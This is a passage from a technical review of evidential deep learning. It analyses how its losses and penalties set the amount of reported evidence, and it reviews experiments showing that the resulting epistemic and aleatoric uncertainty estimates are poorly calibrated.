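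Posterior Network's pseudo-counts depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying a density by N gives examples per unit of volume, so the number of examples near z depends on how large a volume counts as "near". Posterior Network implicitly uses one unit of volume in feature space. Suppose a class has 5,000 examples and its six features follow a standard Gaussian. The density at the centre is (2π)^(−3), or 0.0040, which gives 20 pseudo-counts. If the encoder halves the scale of the features, the density rises by a factor of 2⁶ = 64 and the count becomes 1,290, with no change in the data.

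In higher dimensions the densities of a standard Gaussian become tiny. Charpentier and colleagues therefore suggest a budget that depends on the number of features H:

ln B = ½·[H·ln(2π) + ln(H + 1)]

At the centre of a standard Gaussian, this gives a pseudo-count of √(H + 1), or about 4 for 16 features. The flow can learn a more concentrated density, which gives a higher count. With this budget, the formula for n no longer includes the size of the dataset, so n measures how typical an input is.

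The density depends on the training loss as well as the data. The encoder and the flow train together on the outer log loss with its entropy term, so the network can lower its loss by moving the features closer together. Natural Posterior Network also trains the flow separately before and after the joint training.

### Output functions and zero evidence

Direct parameterisation needs a function that turns raw outputs, which can be negative, into positive parameters. Sensoy and colleagues use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and then add one. Amini and colleagues use the softplus, ln(1 + e^z), a smooth version of the ReLU. Prior Networks and Belief Matching use the exponential without adding one. The table shows the results of applying these functions to the raw outputs (3, 0, −3).

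| Output function | Parameters | S | Mean of the top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU plus one | (4, 1, 1) | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| Softplus plus one | (4.05, 1.69, 1.05) | 6.8 | 0.60 |
| Exponential plus one | (21.1, 2, 1.05) | 24.1 | 0.87 |
| Exponential | (20.1, 1, 0.05) | 21.1 | 0.95 |

Raising a raw output by one adds at most one pseudo-count if a ReLU or softplus converts it to evidence, but multiplies the evidence by about 2.7 if an exponential does. Training adjusts the raw outputs to suit the function, so these differences partly cancel on inputs similar to the training data, but they may not on unfamiliar inputs.

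The ReLU causes a more serious problem during training. If all the raw outputs for an image are negative, every parameter is 1 and small changes in the raw outputs don't affect the loss. The gradient is therefore zero and the network learns nothing from that image, even though the images for which it outputs no evidence are the ones it most needs to learn from.

A smooth function reduces the problem but does not remove it. For example, if there are ten classes, all with raw outputs of −5, the inner log loss with the exponential plus one gives a gradient of about −0.9·e^(−5), or −0.006, for the labelled class. An ordinary classifier with the same raw outputs has a gradient of −0.9, about 150 times as large.

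*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) analyses this failure and proposes adding the term −u·ln(α_y − 1) to the loss, where u is the vacuity, treated as a constant when computing gradients. If α_y is the exponential of the network's raw output for the labelled class, plus one, then ln(α_y − 1) is that raw output. The term's gradient with respect to it is −u, which is close to −1 when the network outputs almost no evidence and shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) extends the analysis to a wider family of output functions and pairs them with suitable regularisers.

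The extra term restarts stalled training by rewarding evidence for every image's label, even when the image is mislabelled or ambiguous. This fixes the optimisation problem but adds no information about how large S should be.

*R-EDL* (2024) replaces the fixed floor of one count per class with a tunable value. It also drops the variance term from the expected squared error, which turns the outer loss into an inner one. A lower floor allows a wider spread around a confident prediction. With ten classes and 90% on one of them, a floor of 1 requires the total count S to be at least 90, while a floor of 0.1 requires only 9. The largest possible standard deviation of that 90% rises from 0.03 to 0.09. The largest possible vacuity, W/S, stays at 0.11 because the prior weight W shrinks by the same factor as the minimum S.

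## What the theorems say the losses reward

Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if reporting one's true belief gives the lowest expected loss. The log loss has this property, which is why an ordinary classifier can learn from labels alone. Similarly, an evidential loss would need to be lowest when the model reports the spread that the data support.

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) use repeated tosses of one coin to propose two minimum requirements. The reported uncertainty should fall, on average, as tosses accumulate. With unlimited tosses, the second-order distribution should shrink to a single point at the coin's true chance of heads. The exact updates for the two coins at the start, Beta(4, 2) and Beta(301, 101), meet both requirements.

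The theorems below give the outputs that minimize each loss, assuming the network can output any parameters for any input. Trained networks only approach these optima, but the optima show which way training pushes the network.

### The outer loss rewards certainty

Most of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, such as the log loss or the squared error, the outer loss is never lower than the loss of the average prediction. Replacing any second-order distribution with a point mass at its mean therefore keeps the prediction the same and never raises the outer loss. Making this replacement at every training input turns any solution into one that is at least as good and has no spread.

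For a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, the average outer log loss is 0.708 for Beta(3, 1), 0.575 for Beta(30, 10) and 0.562 in the limit of infinite S. These values don't depend on the number of tosses, so they are the same for 4 tosses and for 400. A Beta distribution can't be a point mass, so the loss has no minimum, and S can keep growing throughout training.

Bengs and colleagues prove the result for class probabilities and compare it with a simpler mistake. Suppose a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain must guess "rain" or "dry" each day. Guessing "rain" on a random 70% of days and "dry" on the rest is wrong 42% of the time, while always guessing "rain" is wrong 30% of the time. Sampling from one's beliefs lowers accuracy, so a loss that scores the samples rewards predictions that express no uncertainty.

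Jürgens and colleagues extend the theorem to the other families. In the outer loss for a Normal-Inverse-Gamma, the term 1/ν goes to zero as ν grows, and the remaining spread in the variance disappears as α and β grow together. The Gamma's spread also goes to zero as a and b grow with a/b fixed.

### The inner loss has no preference

The inner loss does not determine S for the Dirichlet or ν for the Normal-Inverse-Gamma, so without a penalty their values depend on how training moves the weights.

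In a Dirichlet network with exponential outputs, adding 1 to every class's raw output multiplies every α_k by about 2.7, which changes their sum S but not the predicted probabilities. Jürgens and colleagues point out that ordinary classifiers have the same redundancy, and that statisticians usually remove it by fixing one class's raw output at zero. In the Dirichlet network, this would fix that class's α_k at 1 and make S equal to one divided by the class's predicted probability, so the spread would add no information beyond the predicted probabilities.

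The gradients show what happens if the redundancy stays. For one image, the gradient of the inner log loss with respect to the raw output of class k is m_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors. If that sum starts at zero, the α_k always multiply to one, and

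S = (m₁ · m₂ ⋯ m_K)^(−1/K)

With three classes, a mean of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) then gives S = 4.1, and a mean of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives S = 21.7. The network appears to have more evidence whenever it is more confident, however few examples it was trained on. Optimisers that rescale each gradient, such as Adam, don't follow this rule exactly, but the loss gives them no better signal for setting S.

### A penalty sets the amount of evidence in advance

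Adding a penalty makes the optimum unique. Take the outer log loss with λ times the KL divergence to the flat Dirichlet, which is the Belief Matching loss and, as shown earlier, equivalent to several others. Write q for the network's Dirichlet at an input x. Averaged over the labels that occur there, the loss is

Σ p*_k·E[−ln p_k] + λ·KL(q‖flat)

Multiply this by T = 1/λ. Because the flat density is constant, the KL divergence is the average of ln q(p) plus a constant, and the total becomes

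E[ln q(p) − Σ T·p*_k·ln p_k] + constant

Apart from a constant, the sum inside the brackets is the log density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + T·p*_k. The whole expression is therefore the KL divergence from q to that Dirichlet, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are equal:

α_k = 1 + T·p*_k(x), S = K + T

Shen and colleagues prove a version of this result for any prior and any likelihood, assuming unlimited data and a network that reaches the global minimum of the loss.

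Suppose λ = 0.01 and the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The optimum is Dir(71, 21, 11), with S = 103. The table shows how the optimum changes with λ. The aleatoric column gives the mean entropy of the plausible predictions, which can be compared with the entropy of the true probabilities, 0.802.

| λ | Optimum | S | Standard deviation for class 1 | Aleatoric entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
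| 1 | Dir(1.7, 1.2, 1.1) | 4 | 0.221 | 0.871 |
| 0.1 | Dir(8, 3, 2) | 13 | 0.130 | 0.854 |
| 0.01 | Dir(71, 21, 11) | 103 | 0.045 | 0.810 |
| 0.0001 | Dir(7001, 2001, 1001) | 10,003 | 0.005 | 0.802 |

The formula does not include N, the number of training examples. If N similar photographs all shared these class probabilities, the observed frequency of class 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.014 for a thousand photographs and 0.000014 for a billion. With λ = 0.01, the optimum has a standard deviation of 0.045 in both cases, which would be about right for a hundred photographs. The aleatoric estimate also depends on λ, even though λ has no effect on how random the labels are.

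The problem also occurs with finite data. For repeated tosses of one coin, the observed frequencies replace p*. With λ = 0.01, both 3 heads in 4 tosses and 300 heads in 400 give Beta(76, 26). The loss therefore discards the difference in the amount of evidence, which a second-order distribution should preserve.

This happens because the penalty applies once per training example. As Bengs and colleagues note, a Bayesian prior normally enters once for the whole dataset, so enough data can outweigh it. Here the loss adds the prior again for every example, so the prior's weight relative to the data stays the same as the dataset grows.

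Setting λ = 1/N would solve the problem in the coin example, because T would then equal the number of tosses. It would not work for an image classifier, because every familiar photograph would get S = K + N, whether the training set contained thousands of similar ones or only a few.

A second problem is that, at the optimum, S is the same at every input that the training distribution covers, so vacuity can't rank those inputs. Any differences in S between them come from imperfect fitting or from limits on what the network can output. Density-based networks have such a limit because they compute the evidence from an estimated density. But the loss still pulls that evidence towards T everywhere in the training data, which rewards an encoder for spreading its features evenly.

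For inputs outside the training distribution, the loss has no term, and the network's output is whatever its fitted function happens to give there. Prior Networks add a term by training on foreign images with a flat target. Where familiar and foreign images overlap, the same derivation gives

α_k = 1 + T·w(x)·p*_k(x)

where w(x) is the familiar images' share of the training weight at x. The evidence, T·w(x), is then the output of a detector that separates the two training sets. It can be useful for that purpose, but it still does not count observations.

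### Two losses with different optima

The formula does not cover the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues (2018), which removes the labelled class's evidence before applying the penalty. The optimum of this loss depends strongly on how ambiguous the labels are. If a photograph always has the same label, the penalty is zero and the evidence for that label can grow without limit. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a cause of overconfidence.

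At the other extreme, minimising the 2018 loss numerically for two classes, with the penalty at full weight and the labels split evenly, gives a best output of about Dir(1.12, 1.12), with a vacuity of 0.89. When 90% of the labels agree, S rises to only about 6. These values don't depend on the number of examples, so a large vacuity can mean that the labels conflict, which is aleatoric uncertainty, even when the network has seen many similar examples.

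The *inner* log loss does not depend on S, so adding a KL penalty means that the penalty alone determines S. The ideal output is then the flattest Dirichlet with the right mean. For probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a very small λ, that is about Dir(4.9, 1.4, 0.7), with S = 7. For a fair coin it is Beta(1, 1) for any positive λ, so the ideal output would still be the same as the prior after a billion tosses.

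### The uncertainty budget

Jürgens and colleagues explain the role of the penalty with an "uncertainty budget". Minimising the data loss plus λ times a penalty gives the same solution as minimising the data loss alone while keeping the total penalty to at most some limit t. Suppose a network minimises the combined loss and has a total penalty of t. Any network with a lower data loss must have a larger penalty, because otherwise its combined loss would be lower too.

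The limit applies to the KL divergence from the flat distribution, summed over all training examples. This divergence grows as an output narrows, so the limit caps total certainty. Because the outer loss always rewards more certainty, the optimum reaches this cap, which the designer sets by choosing λ before training.

Their theorem compares this output with the reference distribution, which is the spread of predictions from networks trained on fresh datasets. For any data-generating process, there is some λ for which the two differ at some input. The proof uses a λ small enough that the output's allowed uncertainty is less than the reference distribution's.

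This conclusion is weak on its own because it leaves open whether a better λ would match the reference everywhere. The formula of Shen and colleagues largely rules that out. It gives S = K + T at every familiar input, so a single λ could be right at all of them only if the data supported every prediction equally well.

### Where regression penalties send ν

The same derivation works for real-valued targets and counts when the loss is an outer log loss with a KL penalty towards a conjugate prior. The optimum follows the ordinary update rule, with T in place of the number of observations. For a Normal-Inverse-Gamma, ν rises by T and α by T/2, and for a Gamma, b rises by T. So in all three families, the ideal network outputs T observations' worth of evidence at every familiar input.

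*Deep Evidential Regression* uses the inner log loss with its own penalty, λ·|y − γ|·(2ν + α), so it needs a separate analysis. The Student-t distribution stays the same when ν changes, as long as β = c·ν/(1 + ν). Moving along this line leaves the fit unchanged, but the penalty increases with ν. Consider the earlier example with α = 3 and c = 4, an error of 1 and λ = 0.01:

- At ν = 99, the penalty is 2.01 and 1% of the variance is epistemic.
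- At ν = 1, the penalty is 0.05 and half the variance is epistemic.
- At ν = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0302 and 99% of the variance is epistemic.

Whenever the targets contain noise, a smaller ν therefore gives a lower loss. The optimum lies at the limit where ν and β both go to zero. In that limit, the aleatoric variance vanishes and all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. This happens for any positive λ and any amount of data. It also happens with the corrected evidence total, ν + 2α, because that total increases with ν too.

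This agrees with the theory of Meinert and colleagues. According to Shen and colleagues, Meinert's group showed that the objective is optimised by a degenerate second-order distribution, and concluded that the method's practical success is probably an artefact of optimisation. If a network outputs a sensible ν, training stopped before reaching the optimum, so the value of ν depends on how training went.

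A different penalty sends ν somewhere else. In their regression simulations, Jürgens and colleagues reward the entropy of the whole Normal-Inverse-Gamma instead. The parts of the entropy that involve β and ν are (3/2)·ln β − ½·ln ν. Along the same line, this becomes

ln ν − (3/2)·ln(1 + ν) + constant

which is highest at ν = 2. With the inner loss, the ideal epistemic share is then exactly one third, for any dataset and any positive λ. Even this number depends on a convention. If the entropy is computed over the standard deviation σ instead of the variance σ², the highest point moves to ν = 1 and the share becomes one half. The data and the predictions are identical in all these cases, so the split between noise and ignorance comes entirely from the penalty.

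### Why single labels cannot reward an honest spread

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) extends the idea of a proper scoring rule to second-order distributions and argues that virtually no such rule exists, which suggests that a different loss would not avoid these problems.

A short argument shows the main obstacle. Let ℓ(R, k) be any loss for reporting the second-order distribution R when the label turns out to be k. A forecaster whose actual belief is Q expects label k with probability m_k, the mean of p_k under Q. The expected loss of reporting R is therefore

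Σ m_k·ℓ(R, k)

The expected loss depends on Q only through its mean. Dir(2, 2, 2) and Dir(20, 20, 20) have the same mean, so a forecaster who believes the first and one who believes the second face the same expected loss for every report. If one report is uniquely best for the first forecaster, it is also uniquely best for the second, so it can't be the honest report for both. Under a constant loss, an honest report does as well as any other, but no better.

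The obstacle applies to losses that compare a report with one label. Shen and colleagues stress that it does not rule out training on a target distribution constructed by other means, for example from an ensemble's predictions. It also does not apply when each input has several labels.

A deeper difficulty with learning a spread from frequencies is that the class probabilities at a given input are fixed, though unknown, as Bengs and colleagues note. These probabilities are not repeatedly drawn from a Dirichlet, so there are no draws to learn the spread from. The spread describes a state of knowledge, which depends on prior assumptions as well as on the data.

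### An error in the 2022 proofs

The 2022 paper contained three theorems about coin tossing. The first, which covers the outer loss without a penalty, still holds. The second was that too large a λ prevents the output from shrinking to the true probability, and the third was that too small a λ violates the requirement that uncertainty fall. Shen and colleagues found that the proofs of the second and third theorems treat the differential entropy of a point mass as zero, when it is minus infinity.

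The mistake makes the entropy penalty on a point mass look small. With the right value, the penalty is infinite for any positive λ, so a point mass can't be the optimum. According to Shen and colleagues, the third theorem no longer holds as stated. The second holds in a stronger form, because the formula for S shows that for any fixed positive λ, the spread does not vanish.

The loss can still violate the first requirement in particular cases. For a fair coin and λ = 0.01, the best output after one toss is Beta(101, 1) or Beta(1, 101), with a standard deviation of 0.010. After a billion tosses, it is about Beta(51, 51), with a standard deviation of 0.049. The differential entropy also rises, from −3.6 to −1.6, so by both measures the best output is less certain after a billion tosses than after one.

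### The Bayesian defence

Two papers from 2026 defend the evidential losses as forms of Bayesian inference. Liu and colleagues start from tempered updating, which raises the likelihood to a power τ before multiplying it by the prior. With a flat prior and a single label, the tempered posterior is a Dirichlet with parameter 1 + τ for the labelled class and 1 for each of the others, which is the hand-set target of a Prior Network when τ = T. Training then fits the network's Dirichlet to these posteriors as closely as possible.

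Tang and colleagues reach a similar loss through variational inference, which approximates a difficult posterior with a simpler distribution. They treat the class probabilities of each image as a hidden variable and maximise a lower bound on the log probability of its label:

ln P(y given x) ≥ E[ln P(y given p)] − KL(q‖prior)

This version of the loss uses a Gaussian likelihood, which gives the squared error, and multiplies the KL term by an adjustable weight. Unlike the 2018 loss, it limits the evidence for every class, including the labelled one.

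A defender could accept the algebra above and still object to the conclusion. They could argue that Dir(71, 21, 11) comes from a coherent rule for updating beliefs, in which λ sets how much weight a label gets, and that every Bayesian answer depends on choices like this. Critics agree that epistemic uncertainty has no objective true value, so on this view they can't call the answer wrong just because a different choice would change it.

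This defence establishes that the losses have a consistent derivation. It also gives a reason to prefer a penalty on the whole Dirichlet to one that exempts the labelled class. But the derivation addresses a narrower problem than the one users care about. The model gives each image its own class probabilities, with their own prior and one observed label. Under those assumptions, even a million photographs of herons provide no information about the class probabilities for the next one.

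The network shares information between images because the same weights produce all its outputs. This improves the mean, as in any classifier, but the width still comes from one label counted τ times. An ordinary Bayesian would instead place a prior on the function from images to probabilities, and that prior would lose influence as the dataset grew.

Liu and colleagues concede that the reported uncertainty need not vanish with unlimited data. They therefore call it "distributional", as Malinin and Gales did, instead of epistemic. Using this term avoids a contradiction, but it means giving up the claim that the spread shows how well the data support a prediction.

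Their evidence for the new interpretation is also limited. They find that vacuity rises and falls with mutual information and variance, but all three come from the same Dirichlet and shrink as S grows, so they would agree even if S were meaningless. The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble, measured separately, followed a different trend as they corrupted the images.

The method also changes τ during training. It sets τ to a constant divided by a running total of the network's past values of S, so τ falls as the total grows. The target evidence therefore shrinks with longer training, even if the dataset stays the same.

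Tang and colleagues add a generalisation bound, which limits how much the loss on new examples can exceed the loss on the training set. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But the bound applies only to the loss, and a network can generalise perfectly on a loss whose optimum has the wrong spread. The bound also assumes that the reported uncertainty never falls below some minimum. With ten classes and a minimum vacuity of 0.05, for example, the total evidence can't exceed 190, so under this assumption the spread can't shrink to zero as the data grows.

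They also use the bound to justify starting every class with a count of one. The bound gets tighter as the prior counts get smaller, so one is the best value only because they require counts of at least one.

The Bayesian derivation also does not guarantee a sensible amount of evidence. For CIFAR-10, they set the KL weight to 0.5 after trying several values on validation data. At that weight, the loss as printed is lowest near Dir(1.35, 1, …, 1), which gives the correct class a probability of only about 13%, even for a photograph that always has the same label. The network can still be accurate, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability.

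### Is the reference distribution the right standard?

The reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues has practical advantages as a standard. Anyone who can generate new data can estimate it, it requires no prior over weights, and it normally narrows as N grows. It also uses the same kind of network as the evidential method, so a method's architecture does not count against it.

They don't regard the reference distribution as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. More seriously, it measures how much predictions vary, which is only part of how wrong they might be. A network too simple to fit the data could make the same mistake after every retraining, so the reference distribution would be narrow and centred on the wrong answer. Networks might also extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data, and so agree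 without support from the data.

A two-headed coin shows how variation across datasets differs from ignorance. Every set of four tosses gives four heads, so every estimate of the chance of heads is 1 and the reference distribution has no spread. But someone who has seen only four tosses is still uncertain about the coin. Starting from a flat prior, their exact posterior is Beta(5, 1), which leaves a 5% probability that the chance of heads is below 0.55.

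The reference distribution is therefore a reasonable test of whether a network's output reflects its sensitivity to the training sample, but a method that doesn't match it may still represent ignorance correctly. A Bayesian posterior is a legitimate alternative reference, and it would differ for small samples.

The case against the penalised losses holds under either choice. For a coin with a chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1, the widths of both the reference distribution and the exact posterior shrink roughly as 1/√N. With a fixed λ, the width of the ideal evidential output instead settles at a constant.

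## Experiments in which the right uncertainty is known

On an ordinary dataset, nobody can check whether a reported spread is the right size, because the data include neither the true probabilities nor the range of answers consistent with the evidence. Researchers have to supply both themselves.

If researchers generate the labels, they know the true probability or noise level at every input, and therefore the correct aleatoric uncertainty. If they also generate fresh training sets, they can retrain an ordinary network many times and measure how much its predictions vary, which gives the reference distribution. If they draw the true function from a known prior, Bayes' rule gives the posterior after any training set. With real photographs, they can ask many people to label each one and estimate the label probabilities from the votes, but the votes provide little information about epistemic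 uncertainty.

### A simulated classifier with one input

Jürgens and colleagues ran a simulation with a single input x, drawn uniformly from [0, 0.5], and a label that is 1 with probability

p*(x) = 0.5 + 0.4·sin(2πx)

The probability rises from 0.5 at the left edge to 0.9 in the middle and falls back to 0.5 at the right edge. Most labels are quite random, so estimating even this smooth curve precisely takes a lot of data.

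The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. The reference distribution came from training a small ordinary network, with 32 neurons and two hidden layers, on each of 100 training sets of each size. The evidential network had the same architecture but two outputs, the parameters of a Beta distribution. It was trained with the inner and the outer log loss, with and without a reward for entropy at λ = 0.01. Its 95% intervals were then compared with those of the retrained networks.

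With the outer loss alone, the intervals nearly vanished. The entropy reward widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for x above 0.5, where there were no training data. This happened across sample sizes. The inner loss gave wider intervals in the run the paper shows, but another run on the same data could look very different.

The theorems predict this mismatch. At x = 0, the ideal output for the outer loss with λ = 0.01 is Beta(51, 51), whose 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60 for any number of examples. A reference interval that shrinks as 1/√N would narrow by a factor of about three between 100 and 1,000 examples. For the inner loss with the same λ, the ideal output at x = 0 is Beta(1, 1), whose 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.97.

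Jürgens and colleagues also measured the gap with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into another. They computed it at 100 points between 0 and 1, for λ = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The distance was relatively large both inside and outside the range of the data, and changing λ made little difference to the pattern.

This result is weaker than it looks because the distance also depends on where the output is centred. Suppose the reference is a Gaussian with standard deviation s, and an evidential network's output has exactly the right width but is centred on the estimate from one training set. The distance would still be 0.80s on average, compared with 1.13s for an output with no width. The intervals are therefore better evidence than the distances.

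In the half of the range without data, the reference distribution shows only how small networks extrapolate, because no training set contains evidence that the true probability falls to 0.1 at x = 0.75.

The most direct support for the theorems comes from 40 networks that Jürgens and colleagues trained on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the starting weights. Training ran for up to 15,000 passes through the data. With the outer loss alone, the average Beta parameters were still growing when training ended. The entropy reward made them grow much more slowly.

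With the inner loss, the parameters varied widely from run to run. The entropy reward greatly reduced this variation, but the penalty determined the value that the runs then reached.

### The cubic curve

For regression, Jürgens and colleagues used the test curve from *Deep Evidential Regression*, y = x³, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3 and inputs spread uniformly between −4 and 4. The networks again had 32 hidden units, and the ordinary ones learned both a mean and a noise level.

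The evidential networks predicted the mean about as well as the retrained ordinary networks, but their epistemic uncertainty was wrong. With the outer loss, the distribution of the mean shrank towards a point, while the distribution of the noise variance had not yet. The entropy reward did not bring the spread closer to the reference. In theory, the outer loss with this reward and λ = 0.01 leads to ν = 100, or an epistemic standard deviation of about 0.3, whether there are 100 examples or 1,000. With the inner loss, the parameters again varied widely across 40 restarts.

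Meinert and colleagues studied the same curve with the original regression loss, whose penalty multiplies the error by the evidence. They trained 50 networks from different random weights, each for 500 passes with λ = 0.01. As in the original paper, the reported epistemic uncertainty was large outside the training range. But the aleatoric output was badly wrong. It peaked at about 0.7, although the true noise has a standard deviation of 3 everywhere.

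The width of the Student-t distribution, √(c/α), was close to 3, so the networks had learned the right overall scatter but divided it wrongly between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. With α near 2, these figures imply that ν was about 0.03 at the peak. That would make about 97% of the predictive variance epistemic, even though the peak lies in the middle of 1,000 training points. The theory predicts an error in this direction, because the penalty favours ever smaller values of ν.

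This is why the alternative measures mentioned earlier use the Student-t width for noise and 1/√ν for epistemic uncertainty. On the cubic curve, the width closely matches the true noise, and most of the features that had looked epistemic appear in the aleatoric measure instead. But the width covers all of the predictive scatter, including any from uncertainty about the curve. It works as a measure of noise here because 1,000 points leave little real uncertainty of that kind. The value of 1/√ν has no absolute meaning, so it can only rank inputs by uncertainty.

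Meinert and colleagues also explain why ν carries any useful information. The penalty lowers ν at a rate proportional to the current error. If a network starts by predicting values near zero, its error is about 64 at x = 4 and mostly noise at x = 1. ν therefore falls fastest where the curve is hard to fit, and the first passes through the data largely determine its final value. They conclude that the method uses the speed of learning as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

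Speed of learning may well be related to lack of data, but it also depends on the shape of the curve and the optimiser. A further experiment added a similar penalty to a likelihood that did not contain ν, and the optimiser quickly drove ν to zero within machine precision, even for very small λ. In the original loss, ν is tied to β and α, which slows its decline, and training stops before it reaches zero.

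Replacing the Student-t with a Gaussian of variance β/ν left the uncertainty curves looking similar but made them vary much more between the 50 runs. The Student-t's extra parameter therefore seems to help mainly by stabilising the optimisation.

Another problem appears only when the noise varies, as in a test on a curve that is zero except for a very narrow pulse at x = 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the pulse and 0.1 to the right. Under the original penalty, the epistemic measure partly reflected this difference in noise. Dividing the error by the Student-t width before applying the penalty separated noise from epistemic uncertainty more effectively. On the cubic curve, where the noise is the same everywhere, this change made no significant difference.

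### Changing one factor on real data

With real data, researchers don't know the right value of the uncertainty, but they know how it should respond to some changes. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. Aleatoric uncertainty should not depend on λ, which is only a training setting.

Shen and colleagues applied these two checks to real datasets. Their experiments focus on Prior Networks with reverse KL, Belief Matching, Posterior Network and Natural Posterior Network, all of which have the same ideal output on the training data.

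That ideal output fails both checks, and the effect of λ can be large. Suppose there are ten classes and a photograph always has the same label, so its true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The aleatoric entropy of the ideal output is then 1.49 out of a maximum of 2.30 with λ = 0.1, and 0.009 with λ = 0.0001.

Shen and colleagues present their experiments as evidence that the learned uncertainties have fundamental limitations. They conclude that when evidential methods succeed at practical tasks, it is despite quantifying uncertainty poorly.

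Such checks can rule a method out more easily than they can support one. An epistemic output that stays level as data accumulate can't be measuring a lack of data, but an output may fall as it should and still be far too wide or too narrow.

### Photographs with many labels

Hofman and colleagues include several datasets with many labels per input in their 2026 benchmark. One is CIFAR-10H, which adds votes from human annotators to CIFAR-10 photographs. The share of a photograph's votes that go to each class estimates that class's true probability.

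They use these data to test two kinds of method that output sets. The first outputs a credal set, a set of plausible lists of class probabilities, and a prediction succeeds if the set contains the annotators' vote shares. Methods that succeeded more often did so by giving larger, less informative sets.

The second kind is conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. On a synthetic dataset, four conformal methods came close to that rate on average, but only 61% to 64% of inputs had a set that held at least 90% of the label probability. With only one label per input, this shortfall could be detected only indirectly.

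Neither test scores a Dirichlet, so their results don't directly apply to evidential networks. But a researcher could adapt them by checking, for each photograph, whether the vote shares fall inside the region that holds 90% of the Dirichlet's mass.

Such a test would have to allow for noise in the votes. With 50 votes and a true probability of 0.7, the vote share has a standard deviation of 0.065. For the same probability, the ideal Belief Matching output with λ = 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the vote share would often fall outside the spread of even a perfectly centred Dirichlet. The annotators' votes may also vary more or less than labels from the process that produced the training set, in which case they estimate different probabilities from those the network learned.

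### Tabular data with a known posterior

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in which the right uncertainty is known. It compares 17 methods on regression, including an evidential network trained with the loss from *Deep Evidential Regression*.

Their standard for true uncertainty is the expected loss of a network's prediction, averaged over all the functions that remain plausible after seeing the training data. For squared error, this splits into

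aleatoric: the noise variance at x

epistemic: (posterior variance at x) + (prediction − posterior mean)²

The second term is the squared difference between the network's prediction and the exact posterior mean. After the courier's four trips, for example, the exact posterior for the average trip time had a mean of 12.4 minutes and a variance of 0.84. A network that predicted 14 minutes would have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.84 + (14 − 12.4)² = 3.4.

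Unlike the width of the reference distribution, this term also includes mistakes that every retraining would repeat. The standard also differs from the distance to the truth. If the courier's true average were 14 minutes, the network's error would be zero, but four trips would still be too few to justify any confidence in that answer.

To compute the standard, Wizgall and colleagues took the input columns of 13 real tables (4 to 21 columns each) and replaced the targets with synthetic ones. They drew each true function from one of three priors: a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions that specifies how strongly values at different inputs are related), a sum of 200 decision trees, or a small Bayesian neural network. They then added noise in one of four patterns. In half the conditions, they left the outermost fifth of the input space out of the training data.

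This gave 312 conditions with ten repetitions each. Conditioning the same prior on the training data gives the correct posterior, exactly for Gaussian processes and by sampling for the other two. In a check, the posterior's 90% intervals contained the true function 90% of the time.

Each method's score was the rank correlation between its reported uncertainty and the true value across inputs. The methods' average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric. The two worst methods were the evidential network and DEUP, which trains a second network to predict the first one's errors. For epistemic uncertainty, these two came last under all three priors.

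Two methods, VLGP and SNGP-Het, agreed best with both targets. VLGP uses one Gaussian process for the function and another for the noise. SNGP-Het limits how much each layer of a network can stretch its inputs, which helps keep distances between inputs intact, and puts an approximate Gaussian process on top. For every method, the epistemic output matched the posterior variance better than it matched the full standard, so these outputs tended to leave out the methods' systematic errors.

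Rank correlation, like AUROC, ignores the size of the uncertainty, so the evidential network did poorly even though it didn't have to get the scale right. This result challenges a common defence of evidential methods, that their outputs can still order inputs from more to less certain.

Part of the problem is that the noise affects the epistemic output. Some correlation between the two is correct, because noisier observations leave more uncertainty about the function. The table compares the rank correlation between each method's two outputs with the correlation between the true quantities. (The last column differs between methods because the full standard depends on each method's predictions.)

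| Method | Between the two outputs | True, using posterior variance | True, using the full standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with Normal-Inverse-Gamma outputs | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Ensemble | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The boosted trees' epistemic output ranked the inputs in essentially the same order as their aleatoric output, so as a ranking it added nothing.

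Wizgall and colleagues attribute the excess to the formulas and the penalty. The epistemic output is the aleatoric output divided by ν, and the penalty lowers ν where the noise is high. Even when the predicted mean is right, the average absolute error is 0.8 times the noise's standard deviation, so doubling the noise doubles the penalty's pressure towards a small ν.

Non-evidential methods can also produce excess correlation. SWAG, which samples networks from around the end of a training run, had the same correlation of 0.57 between its outputs.

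The tuning procedure may have put the evidential network at a disadvantage. For every condition, Wizgall and colleagues tried 30 settings of each method and kept the one whose total predictive variance best fitted held-out targets. This criterion can't distinguish a good split of the variance from a bad one, which matters most for a method whose split depends on λ. But anyone tuning the network on real data has the same problem, and Amini and colleagues list choosing λ as one of their method's primary limitations.

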